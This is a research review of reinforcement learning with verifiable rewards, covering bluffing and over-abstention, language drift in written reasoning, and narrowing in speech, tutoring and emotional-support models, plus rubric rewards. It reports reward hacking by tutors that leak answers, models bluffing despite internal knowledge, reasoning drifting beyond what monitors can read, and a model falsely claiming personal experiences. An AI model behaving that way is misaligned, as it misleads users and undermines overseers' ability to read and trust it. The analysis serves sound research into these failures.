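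A bluffing model may still distinguish true from false internally. On the logic task, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one statement that followed from the facts and one that didn't, the classifier ranked the pair correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The models' activations still contained a distinction that the models no longer reported. Similarly, the Countdown models could still finish solutions that they no longer started themselves.

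### Collapse into "I don't know"

A penalty for errors can make a model abstain too often. With a penalty c, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c. Adding c to each reward gives 1 + c, c and 0 without changing the differences between them. "I don't know" now has a certain reward, while answering is risky. The condition pr/b > 1 becomes p > c/(1 + c), the same threshold as before. Bottman and Oblomkov identify this threshold with Chow's rule, a 1970 result on when a classifier should decline to classify.

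The school-mathematics model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so the critical penalty was about 2.3. With a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering in the only run. With a penalty of about 9, it collapsed in both runs and ended up answering at most 3% of the problems.

Under Chow's rule, a model facing a penalty of 9 should abstain only when its confidence is below 90%. A model with 70% average accuracy on school mathematics is probably more confident than that on many problems, but the trained model abstained on nearly everything. One likely reason is that an update on one problem changes the verdict on others. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this influence in the logic task and found that, at the start, an update moved the verdict on almost every problem by a similar amount, like a shift in one general bias.

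Setting the reward for the honest verdict too high did similar harm in the code experiments. Before training, the two models labelled 80% and 74% of correct programs as correct. After training, these shares were 79% and 78% at a ratio of 2, but 45% and 52% at a ratio of 3, because the models had started reporting bugs in correct programs as well. A developer therefore can't guard against bluffing just by making the reward for honesty as large as possible.

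### Lost knowledge or more attempts?

A model can give more wrong answers without knowing less. The quiz model's overall score rose from 50% to 54%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 71% to 54%. If its original 700 answers didn't change, its accuracy on questions attempted both times stayed at 71%. All three comparisons are correct, but reporting only one could make the same training look like a gain, a loss or no change.

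Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, raise this objection mainly against reported gains. They argue that some improvements shrink or vanish once both models get the same number of attempts and the test excludes problems that may have been in the training data. The objection also applies to reported costs. Their comparison on factual questions separates willingness to answer from accuracy on the questions that models of the same size both attempted:

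| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (trained by imitation) | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The Qwen and DeepSeek rows use different question sets, so models can only be meaningfully compared within a family. The Qwen models answered far more often after training, but their accuracy on shared questions barely changed. DeepSeek-R1 also abstained much less than DeepSeek-V3, but its accuracy and calibration improved.

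Imitation alone removed nearly as many abstentions as reinforcement learning did, which weakens the case that RLVR in particular is to blame. However, the imitation model learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RLVR, so it may have copied DeepSeek-R1's tendency not to abstain.

The objection is weaker against Song and colleagues, who tested the same models before and after training, using questions for which any definite answer is a mistake. Their test has a different weakness, because they counted a response as a refusal only if its final answer was exactly "I don't know". A model that explained what was missing and then gave a number would count as having hallucinated.

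### Drift in the language of reasoning

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer can change even without competition, because the check does not score it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies how this reasoning becomes unusual, ungrammatical or unreadable. This matters to developers who read the reasoning to find out what a model is trying to do.

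They define language drift as the average KL divergence between people's responses to a prompt and the model's. It is large when the model gives very low probability to responses that people would give. Their first theorem concerns rewards for final answers only. For any initial model and any limit on drift, there is a sequence of models starting from it in which expected reward never falls but the last model's drift exceeds the limit. Their second theorem concerns models that learn by imitating worked solutions. If the fit to those solutions never gets worse, drift cannot exceed some finite bound. The results differ because imitation scores every word of the reasoning, while expected reward depends only on the total probability of reaching the right answer, whatever the wording.

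Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the first theorem shows what the reward permits, not what training will do. Their definition of language drift also includes mode collapse, even when the text stays readable. If people explain a problem in two equally common and clear ways, a model that uses one of them 99% of the time has a drift of 1.6 nats. At 99.9999%, the drift is 6.2 nats, and it grows without limit as the other explanation disappears, although every sentence is still plain English.

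A third theorem shows that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot keep reasoning readable without giving up performance on the hardest tasks. But the theorem would hold even if all the reasoning were perfectly clear, because people make mistakes. If people get a problem right 80% of the time and a model gets it right 99% of the time, the model's answers alone account for at least 0.43 nats of drift. At 99.9999% accuracy, they account for at least 2.26 nats.

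The researchers accept that changes in the answers alone can produce the drift, but reply that this is still drift in language. If a model wrote the same faulty reasoning that people write on a hard problem and then gave the right answer, its words would no longer mean what they used to. That is a fair point about such a model, but another model could write new reasoning that is both correct and clear, and the theorem does not rule this out. The researchers also did not test the trade-off experimentally. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language lowered performance only slightly.

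Their experiments address the narrower question of when drift occurs in practice. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with DAPO and separately by imitating written solutions, five times each. To measure readability, they cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and asked three other models to guess the answer it was leading to without seeing the problem. They counted reasoning as more readable when the guesses were more accurate.

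| Base model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after RLVR | Readability after RLVR, relative to imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 |

For accuracy before training, a response counts as correct if its first or last answer is right, because the untrained models often kept writing new problems after solving the one they were given. Qwen could already do most of the task and mainly had to learn to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and their reasoning became harder to follow than that of the imitation-trained models. It was still harder to follow when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. They conclude that drift arises on tasks that are new to the base model.

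Llama and Gemma models from different RLVR runs were also worse at reading one another's reasoning than their imitation-trained counterparts were. Each run seems to have produced its own habits of language, as one would expect if the reward didn't constrain the wording. This also suggests that a model trained on the same task wouldn't necessarily be good at monitoring another model's reasoning.

The pattern fits the hypothesis, but only one of the three models was already competent at the task, and it came from a different family from the other two. The baseline was also models trained by imitation, rather than the same models before training. Imitating tidy human solutions may have made reasoning easier to follow, so part of the gap may come from an improvement in the imitation-trained models rather than a decline in the reward-trained ones.

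### Measuring what spreads a trait

Abstention and readability can both decline while the reward rises, so the reward curve cannot show why either changed. To help explain such changes, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to replace qualitative arguments about why misaligned traits spread with quantities that researchers can compare and test, and then to change the pressure responsible.

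Adding up the GRPO advantages of the rollouts that have a trait gives a rough measure of the direct pressure on that trait. In the group of eight above, the total for abstaining was about −1.5. For a trait that appears equally often in right and wrong answers to the same problem, such as a preference for "hence" over "so", the total should average zero. If that trait spreads anyway, the cause must be something other than the reward for responses that contain it.

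A trait can have a positive total without itself helping. If longer responses are more often correct and also contain more odd phrasing, the odd phrasing will get a positive total too. Separating the effects of length and phrasing requires an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed.

In one such experiment in the bluffing study, honest attempts earned more than bluffs on buggy programs (at a ratio of 1.25). Yet one code model at first became less honest, and after ten steps it identified only 26% of the buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov suspected that the correct programs in the training set were the cause, because CORRECT is the right answer for those and learning to give it could carry over to buggy programs. When they trained on buggy programs alone, the model identified 92% of them after ten steps, which suggests that the pressure to answer CORRECT came from the correct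 programs. But those programs had also kept the model accurate, and without them it called every correct program buggy by step 30.

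## What does collapse look like in dialogue models?

A conversation rarely has a right answer that a program can check, so developers who want to train a dialogue model on a single reward score a proxy, such as whether the model labelled a recording correctly, whether a simulated student can now solve a problem, or how a simulated user feels at the end. These proxies leave out much of what makes a conversation good, so the most likely kind of collapse is the loss of unscored behaviour. Developers have reported this loss in speech and tutoring models, with much better evidence for tutoring. Emotional support is harder to classify because a model trained on one score improved at nearly everything its developers rated.

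### Speech models and the "verifiable reward trap"

The *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (StepFun, 2026) describes a "verifiable reward trap" in models that take a recording as input and reason about it in text before replying. RLVR rewards these models for producing the right label, number or short fact, however they phrase the reply. According to the report, long training of this kind makes the models more accurate on tests, but their replies become terse, mechanical and emotionally flat.

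StepFun had trained the previous version, Step-Audio-R1, in roughly this way. According to the *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), the model earned 0.8 for a correct answer to an audio question and another 0.2 for including any reasoning. For text questions, only the answer counted. StepFun used no KL penalty.

This reward doesn't favour curt replies over warm ones, so it cannot by itself explain why the tone would become curt. The training questions may explain it. They were 2,000 mathematics and coding problems and 3,000 spoken questions, and a brisk style that suits such questions could carry over to conversation. StepFun did not test this explanation.

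The company did run one controlled experiment on a related change, training the earlier model with and without the 0.2 bonus for reasoning. Without the bonus, the average response shrank from about 3,000 tokens to under 1,500 within 60 iterations, while with it responses stayed between 2,300 and 2,800 tokens late in training. Accuracy on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, was 76.5% without the bonus and 77.7% with it. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) lists rewards for the length of reasoning as a way to prevent such "reasoning collapse".

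However, StepFun's scheme gives the full bonus for any reasoning, even a single sentence. This discourages skipping reasoning altogether but doesn't encourage writing 2,500 tokens instead of 200. Without the bonus, the model may have stopped reasoning in about half its responses and reasoned at the old length in the rest, which would also halve the average. Either way, the experiment is about the reasoning before the reply, so it doesn't address the complaint that the replies themselves are flat.

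For Step-Audio-R1.5, StepFun added a reward model that compares each reply with a reference reply to the same conversation. If the example comes with a rubric, the reward model judges by its criteria. Otherwise it gives an overall preference. Four of the eight reported tests show the range of results:

| Test | What it covers | Step-Audio-R1 | Step-Audio-R1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMultiChallenge | Memory, instructions and consistency over several turns | 24.61 | 41.15 |
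| Step-DU | Questions about the speaker's own voice | 64.37 | 82.76 |
| Big Bench Audio | Multi-step logic from speech | 98.29 | 98.30 |
| Spoken MQA | Spoken mathematics | 95.06 | 93.74 |

StepFun takes these results as evidence that human feedback frees a model from the trap. But the new recipe also includes a KL penalty and mid-training on audio and text reasoning, followed by fine-tuning on multi-turn conversations. StepFun chose those conversations to teach the model to keep track of context, follow instructions and cope with interruptions, which are close to the skills AudioMultiChallenge tests. The report has no comparison in which only the reward changes, so it doesn't show whether the reward caused the 16.54-point gain or the small loss in spoken mathematics.

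The tests are also a poor match for the complaint about flat replies. The model writes its replies as text and all eight tests score text, so none of them measures intonation. A terse, flat reply could get full marks on AudioMultiChallenge if the model remembered what the user had said. Step-DU has only 87 recordings, and its large gain amounts to 16 more correct answers. StepFun's account is believable as an observation by people who work with these models every day, but the report contains no measurement of flatness before or after RLVR.

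One remark in the report suggests that the problem can also occur with rewards that aren't simply right or wrong. StepFun found that when it trained on its two kinds of judgment one after the other, the second stage damaged behaviour learned in the first, so it trained on both together.

### Tutors that give away the answer

A good tutor often withholds the answer so that the student has to work it out. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters to tutor a simulated student in mathematics. A Llama model, which did not change during training, played the student. After each conversation, the student attempted the problem several times with the whole conversation still in view. The main reward was

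reward = share of the student's attempts that are correct − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the conversation, 0 if not)

Copies of another language model judged whether the tutor had leaked the answer and whether it had been helpful. λ sets the penalty for a rejection. When λ is zero, the reward depends only on the student's success and on following the required format.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that leak the solution |
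|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training the tutor with no penalty (λ = 0) tripled the rate at which it leaked the answer. The student could copy the answer from the conversation, so giving it away was the easiest way to raise the reward. Tutors trained with a low penalty did this even when instructed not to, sometimes by asking a question such as "2+3=?" that left the student nothing else to work out. This is reward hacking, because the reward was meant to measure learning. It is also a loss of unscored behaviour, because the untrained tutor withheld the solution in about 70% of conversations.

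The cause is far better isolated here than in the speech case, because the starting model, problems, student and algorithm stayed the same while λ changed. The trade-off is uneven, though, since the tutor with λ = 1.0 did worse on both measures than the one with λ = 0.75, and the student improved more at λ = 1.25 than at either. Small differences between neighbouring settings therefore mean little, but the fall from 89.5% to 25.1% is much too large to dismiss.

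An example shows how large the penalty λ needs to be. Suppose a student succeeds 90% of the time after hearing the answer and 60% of the time after good hints. Telling scores 0.9 − λ on average and hinting scores 0.6, so hinting scores higher once λ exceeds 0.3. Above λ = 1, every rejected conversation scores lower than every accepted one. Yet the tutor with λ = 1.25 leaked in 15.1% of conversations. With that penalty, leaking can raise the reward only if the judges miss it or would have rejected the conversation anyway. The training judges may well have missed some leaks, since a different model counted leaks in the test.

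Removing the student's success from the reward caused the opposite problem. A tutor rewarded only for the judges' approval leaked in 3.4% of conversations, but it raised the student's solve rate by 7.6 points, less than the untrained tutor did.

### A better exam and a longer list of criteria

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, argue that the earlier study measured learning wrongly. In their version, the student takes a test on a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. The software replaces everything the tutor said with "(hidden)", so the student can draw only on what it wrote itself. The reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. For example, a student who solves the new problem 20% of the time before the conversation and 40% afterwards has gained 0.20 out of a possible 0.80, for a reward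 of 0.25.

The tutor must also make only correct statements and must not hand over the solution. If a judge finds that it has failed either condition, a fixed penalty replaces the reward.

Handing over the answer no longer helps the student on the new exam, but a tutor trained without the two conditions still does it more often. Macina and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter tutor this way, and it handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the tutor trained with the conditions. The student's gain was nearly the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. Macina and colleagues explain that training does not remove a behaviour that carries no penalty.

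This result is unsurprising, because training puts no direct pressure on behaviour that leaves the reward unchanged. But the experiment can't show whether the 61% reflects an old habit of telling or one that training strengthened. The untrained tutor handed over the solution in only 17% of conversations, but Macina and colleagues consider that figure unreliable because 70% of the tutor's turns reached the student empty. The comparison also used one random seed and one model size.

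Even with the better exam and both conditions, the tutor used some good teaching methods less often or not at all. Macina and colleagues sorted the moves of their 27-billion-parameter tutor into 13 types. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% of its moves to 41.4%, and requests to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%, so these two types together went from about a third of all moves to nearly two thirds. Explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%, and the tutor completely stopped asking students to work independently.

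Macina and colleagues explain that independent work helps students over several problems, whereas each training conversation covers only one. Time spent on it therefore does not improve the exam result. The tutor became better at the kind of teaching the exam measures, but it lost independent work as a method. Encouragement, which the reward does not measure, hardly changed (1.7% to 2.0%).

The other remedy is to have the judge score more qualities. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored tutoring on eight dimensions, including accuracy, avoiding leaks, guiding by questions, adapting to the student and emotional support. The tutor's score for avoiding leaks, as rated by a judge not used in training, rose from 41.1 out of 100 before training to 76.5 afterwards. In blind comparisons, experienced teachers preferred the trained tutor to the original by 64% to 31%, but preferred GPT-5.1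 to the trained tutor by 52% to 38%.

Including leak avoidance among the rewarded dimensions was not enough to reduce leaks. Chang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time and scored the results with their own reward model. Reinforcement learning on the plain average of the dimensions raised the score for helping students reflect on their own thinking from 57.9 to 90.8, but the score for avoiding leaks fell from 75.9 to 74.1. When they normalised each dimension separately before averaging, the leak score rose to 84.7. A likely reason is that in a plain average, the dimensions on which the rollouts differ most have the most influence on the update.

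Conversations also grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7 because the reward's eight dimensions did little to discourage extra turns. A penalty for extra turns later brought them back to 6.9 rounds, but the score for guidance through questions fell from 93.3 to 88.6.

Nearly half the improvement in avoiding leaks came before any reinforcement learning. Imitating conversations written by a larger model raised the score from 63.8 to 75.9, and the final score was 89.3. Chang and colleagues also did not train a tutor on a single reward, so their results cannot show how much better eight dimensions are than one.

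Leak rates from different studies are not comparable, so PEARL's 76.5 should not be ranked against another study's 31%. When Macina and colleagues re-tested the 2025 tutor, it handed over the solution in 83% of conversations, and its starting model did so in 93%. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had reported 29.3% for that starting model. The two tests used different judges and problems, and Macina and colleagues also counted help that left the student only trivial work as a leak.

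Within each study, however, leaking answers fell most clearly when training penalised it directly. Leaking remained common when tutors were trained with the harder exam alone, or with a list of criteria in which other criteria could outweigh it. None of these studies measured learning in real pupils, and the simulated gain is a weak guide to teaching. Tutors that gave away the answer in 83% to 93% of conversations still achieved gains of 0.13 to 0.14, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for competent tutors.

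### Comfort from a single mood score

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to support people who are upset. A larger language model plays each user, who has a personality, a troubling situation and a hidden wish, such as for praise or practical advice. After every reply, the larger model updates the user's mood score, which ranges from 0 to 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

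Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable because the simulator reasons through fixed steps before changing the score. The reward is still a language model's judgment, and unlike a check on a final answer, it can depend on anything in the conversation. RLVER therefore tests what happens when the reward is a single number that summarises many qualities.

The average final mood rose from 13.3 to 79.2 for the best version, which wrote down its thoughts before each reply. The share of conversations ending with a mood below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Praise became more common, and what Wang and colleagues call "deep empathy" became about eight times as common in the best run. Advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare.

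The model seems to have settled on soothing everyone, whatever they need. Half of the 500 users in the training set wanted advice, analysis or help reflecting on what had happened, and the other half wanted agreement, empathy, praise or someone to listen. A model that matched its replies to these wishes would presumably offer analysis or advice often.

A behaviour has to decline before it counts as lost, and Wang and colleagues found that advice was already rare when training began. At first, a turn containing advice lowered the user's mood by about four points on average, but by the end of the best run, such turns raised it. A separate language model rated five abilities, including suggesting workable solutions, and every version trained with the standard simulator improved on the starting model in all five. The best version's scores in mathematics, coding and following instructions changed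 by less than two points.

This evidence suggests that the model learned when advice was welcome and kept the ability to give it. RLVER is a possible counterexample to the idea that training on one number must narrow a dialogue model. It doesn't show that checking only the final answer would avoid narrowing, because a mood score can also reflect tone, timing and tact.

The model may have learned the preferences of its simulated user rather than how to meet people's needs in general. Wang and colleagues note that their standard simulated user may respond well to general encouragement even if the reply ignores the user's hidden wish. The instructions for writing the users' backgrounds also put the hidden wish ahead of seeking specific advice.

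Wang and colleagues also tried training with a stricter user, who revealed less about their wish and warmed only to replies that addressed it. This gave worse results, even when the test used strict users too. On that test, the version that thought before replying scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 after training with the easier user. Wang and colleagues suggest that strict users gave the model too little positive feedback to learn from. The failed coding runs had a similar problem, with too few successes.

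The clearest sign of narrowing comes from versions trained without the thinking step. Wang and colleagues report that these tended towards safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you". Versions trained with the thinking step had the same reward, so the reward alone does not explain the generic replies. Wang and colleagues do not say how often these replies appeared, and their description is hard to reconcile with their own ratings, in which one of the versions without the thinking step scored highest for suggesting solutions.

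### Does the improvement carry over?

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, re-tested RLVER alongside their own method, CARE. They used three benchmarks, each with three language models as judges. All the models in this table started from the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Benchmark | Judge | Starting model | RLVER | CARE, built on RLVER |
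|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 91.4 |
| SentientBench | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 98.9 |
| SentientBench | GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 96.5 |
| EQBench3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 44.2 | 55.9 |
| EQBench3 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 43.4 | 44.0 | 59.6 |
| EQBench3 | GPT-5.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 37.7 |
| EMPA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 26.1 | 95.8 |
| EMPA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 16.0 | 14.7 | 83.5 |
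| EMPA | GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 | 38.4 |

RLVER made its large gains on SentientBench, which uses the same kind of simulated user that supplied its reward. On EQBench3, which tests emotional intelligence through role-play and the analysis of transcripts, it was hardly distinguishable from the model it started from. On EMPA, which evaluates a whole supportive conversation, its score rose under one judge and fell slightly under the other two, by margins close to the variation between runs. RLVER therefore seems to have learned a skill narrower than general empathy, but these results do not show that it lost any ability.

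Huang and colleagues also counted the strategies in the models' replies. They found that RLVER relied on paraphrasing and advice, whereas Wang and colleagues reported that advice was rare. The two studies used different conversations and categories. Some of the disagreement may be about names, because Wang and colleagues' category of deep empathy includes restating the user's problem, which another scheme could count as paraphrasing. That would not explain why the studies differ on advice. The pattern that made RLVER look collapsed will remain uncertain until someone applies one scheme to the same conversations before and after training.

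CARE replaces RLVER's mood score with a rubric that changes at every turn. A separate model reads the conversation so far and writes criteria for how well the next reply should understand the situation, acknowledge feelings and strengthen the user's ability to act. It also weights these three headings, and a judge scores the possible replies against the weighted criteria. Acknowledging feelings usually carried the most weight until around the eighth turn, when understanding the situation overtook it. Even this reward gave little weight throughout to practical help, which falls under strengthening the user's ability to act.

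To find out which part mattered, Huang and colleagues trained versions with one element changed and scored them on SentientBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge. The full method scored 91.4. Giving the three headings equal weight reduced this to 64.2, and using the same six criteria at every turn reduced it to 41.6. Training on a single score from a learned reward model reduced it to 22.9.

The version with six fixed criteria did no better than RLVER, which trained on a single mood score and scored 46.5 on the same test. The comparison favours RLVER somewhat, since it trained with the kind of user that the benchmark uses. Still, the benefit depended on criteria that suited the moment, not just on having more of them. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds related to psychology also preferred CARE, choosing its reply 51.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for RLVER's and 23.9% for that of a third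 method, MICA.

All these figures measure how good the replies are, so a model can score well while using the same tactic in every turn. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) measures this repetition using a list of empathic tactics drawn up by psychologists. Language models reused the same tactics from turn to turn at nearly twice the rate of human supporters. Standard measures of text similarity did not detect this, presumably because a model can validate and reassure in different words each time.

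In the same study, a reward that combined reply quality with a change of tactics between turns reduced repetition by 26.3% in a four-billion-parameter model. The model's empathy score was 25.3% higher than before this training. Encouraging varied wording did not produce varied tactics, and rewarding a wider range of tactics within a single turn made the replies less empathetic. These results do not show that RLVR caused the repetition. Applying the same count to RLVER before and after training would show whether its additional empathy comes from many different tactics or a few repeated ones.

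## How do multi-dimensional rubrics work, and why are they argued to prevent collapse?

PEARL and CARE, two of the dialogue methods in the previous section, scored several qualities of a reply at once. A rubric generalises this idea into a list of written criteria, usually weighted, that a judge model applies to each response. Because a rubric covers more than a single check does, it might be expected to keep a model from narrowing. This argument is fairly strong for loss of unscored behaviour and for runs that stall because nearly every attempt fails. It is much weaker for mode collapse, because the trainer usually adds the scores into a single reward before the policy learns from them.

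### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a user writes, "My dog died last night and I have to give a presentation tomorrow. I don't know how I'll cope." The policy produces four replies, and the judge answers yes or no to each of four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a practical step for tomorrow | 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
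| Acknowledges the loss | 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Asks what would help | 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| Stays under 100 words | 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **GRPO advantage** | | +1.31 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −1.51 |

The reward is the weight of the criteria that the reply meets, divided by the weight of all the criteria:

reward = (w_1 c_1 + … + w_k c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

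Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the judge answers yes and 0 if it answers no. Reply 1 meets criteria worth 4, 3 and 1, so it earns 8/10. The division makes scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. GRPO then treats the result like any other reward, subtracting the group's mean (0.475) and dividing by its standard deviation (0.249).

A single check is a rubric with one criterion, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards*. If the only criterion were the practical step, replies 1 and 2 would each get an advantage of +1, and replies 3 and 4 would each get −1. Training would reinforce a brusque list of tips as strongly as a kind and useful reply, and discourage a warm reply as strongly as an empty one.

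### Two early statements

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote a separate rubric for each question using a reference answer, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric requires the response to apply the standard formula, which gives 780 units, but to recommend only about 150 units at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous.

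They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. One version used the weighted sum above. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The second version did best. It scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench (5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics) and 7% higher on GPQA than a model trained on ratings from a judge without a rubric.

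A smaller experiment separates the effect of using a rubric from the effect of the information in it. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, the model scored 23.9% when its judge in training had neither a rubric nor a reference answer. It scored 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer, 32.0% when the judge had a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer, and 35.9% when the rubric was based on the reference answer. In a related test, rubrics with only the essential criteria did slightly worse than full ones (34.9% against 37.2%), but removing the importance labels did not lower the score.

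These results show that rubrics can produce better single responses than an unguided rating, but they provide little evidence about collapse. Gunjal and colleagues did not compare a rubric with a single right-or-wrong check, and their tests used the model's most likely response to each prompt, so they didn't measure variety. The best version also did not use the weighted sum, so its success doesn't depend on adding up separate verdicts. GPT-4o-mini judged the HealthBench responses in both training and testing, a problem the multiple-choice GPQA result doesn't have.

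Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) worked on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They assembled more than 10,000 rubrics, some written by people and some by language models, and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 examples. The first stage of training covered instructions with checkable constraints, and the second covered creative and social tasks. The average score on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following rose from 65.3 to 70.5. The score on one of these, Judgemark, rose 13 points, and without it the average gain is 3.9. The researchers report that the model kept its general abilities. This was true on average, but its score fell from 63.0 to 60.4 on GPQA and from 63.8 to 59.4 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test.

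Huang and colleagues also warn that relying on a single rubric invites exploitation, but that adding rubrics indiscriminately brings only marginal gains. A "single rubric" here may have several criteria, so the warning is about training on one narrow set of standards. It rests on the team's experience, since the paper reports no experiment that varies only the number of rubrics.

### Scoring what a single check ignores

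Developers used rubrics mainly for reasons other than preventing collapse. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists three: people can read the criteria, developers can control what earns reward, and the criteria can evolve along with the model. The argument that rubrics prevent collapse combines three other claims: rubrics score qualities that a single check ignores, partial credit separates responses that a binary check would score the same, and many criteria are harder to exploit than one.

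The claim about ignored qualities is the best supported. In the example, a reply that stops acknowledging the loss earns 0.3 less reward, whereas under the single check its reward would not change. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, similarly points out that a check on the final answer does not measure the quality of the reasoning.

*RUBAS* (2026) tested this by removing one dimension at a time from a rubric for agents, which are models that act through software tools. With the full rubric, the agent scored 84.1 for safety. Without the dimension for safe responses, it scored 72.1, and its usefulness barely changed. Removing the dimension for safe choice of tools lowered the safety score by 5.7 points. Both losses are consistent with the idea that a quality declines once it is no longer rewarded. However, removing the dimension for safe tool inputs raised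 the safety score by 6.2 points and lowered usefulness by 3.8, so a dimension's name doesn't always indicate which quality it protects.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with whole rubrics. The model got somewhat worse at skills its rubrics left out. Training only on creativity and empathy rubrics lowered scores on two instruction-following benchmarks by about six points each, while training only on instruction-following rubrics lowered the emotional intelligence score by 2.2 points.

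Including a quality in the rubric doesn't always protect it. PEARL's tutor leaked more answers when its reward was a plain average of eight dimensions, even though avoiding leaks was one of them. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) likewise describes a run in which the total reward rose while the reward for conciseness steadily fell. Qualities the rubric omits are as unprotected as they are under a single check, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives factual precision and relevance as examples.

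A rubric can also directly discourage a quality that it omits. One of Huang and colleagues' style rubrics treats any hint of artificiality as a significant failure. Huang and colleagues asked the original model and the trained one, "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The original model replied that it has no personal experiences and offered to help the user explore the question. The trained model described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with aching legs and numb fingers. Huang and colleagues present this as a success in style, and a user who wanted a story might agree. But the trained model was no longer candid about what it is, and nothing in the rubric would have penalised that. This single example can't show how common the change was.

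### Partial credit

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) states the argument for partial credit formally. A binary check has two reward levels, whereas k yes-or-no criteria allow 2^k patterns of verdicts, so four criteria allow 16. Summing the verdicts with the example's weights gives 11 distinct rewards, and equal weights would give only five. Even five levels can rank a group of attempts that all fail the check, from which the policy would otherwise learn nothing.

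*ARBOR* (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching for information. It counted the groups in which every attempt earned the same reward for its final answer, then added rubric scores for the search itself. The scores created differences in 32% to 42% of these tied groups. The effect was largest when every answer in the group was wrong, with 54% to 61% fewer ties. This is good evidence that rubrics can provide a training signal when the final-answer reward is the same for every attempt.

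However, a reward signal is useful only if it favours progress on the task. In Wang's household experiment, a small reward for accurate predictions also gave failed attempts different scores, but the model ended up completing no tasks. The same arithmetic applies to a rubric. Suppose four replies to the grieving user meet none of the first three criteria, and only one is under 100 words. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the short reply gets an advantage of +1.73, although its brevity brings it no closer to comforting the user. A perfect reply grouped with three that score 0 would get the same advantage. Partial credit therefore helps most when the easy criteria are steps towards the hard ones, as a sensible search is a step towards a correct answer.

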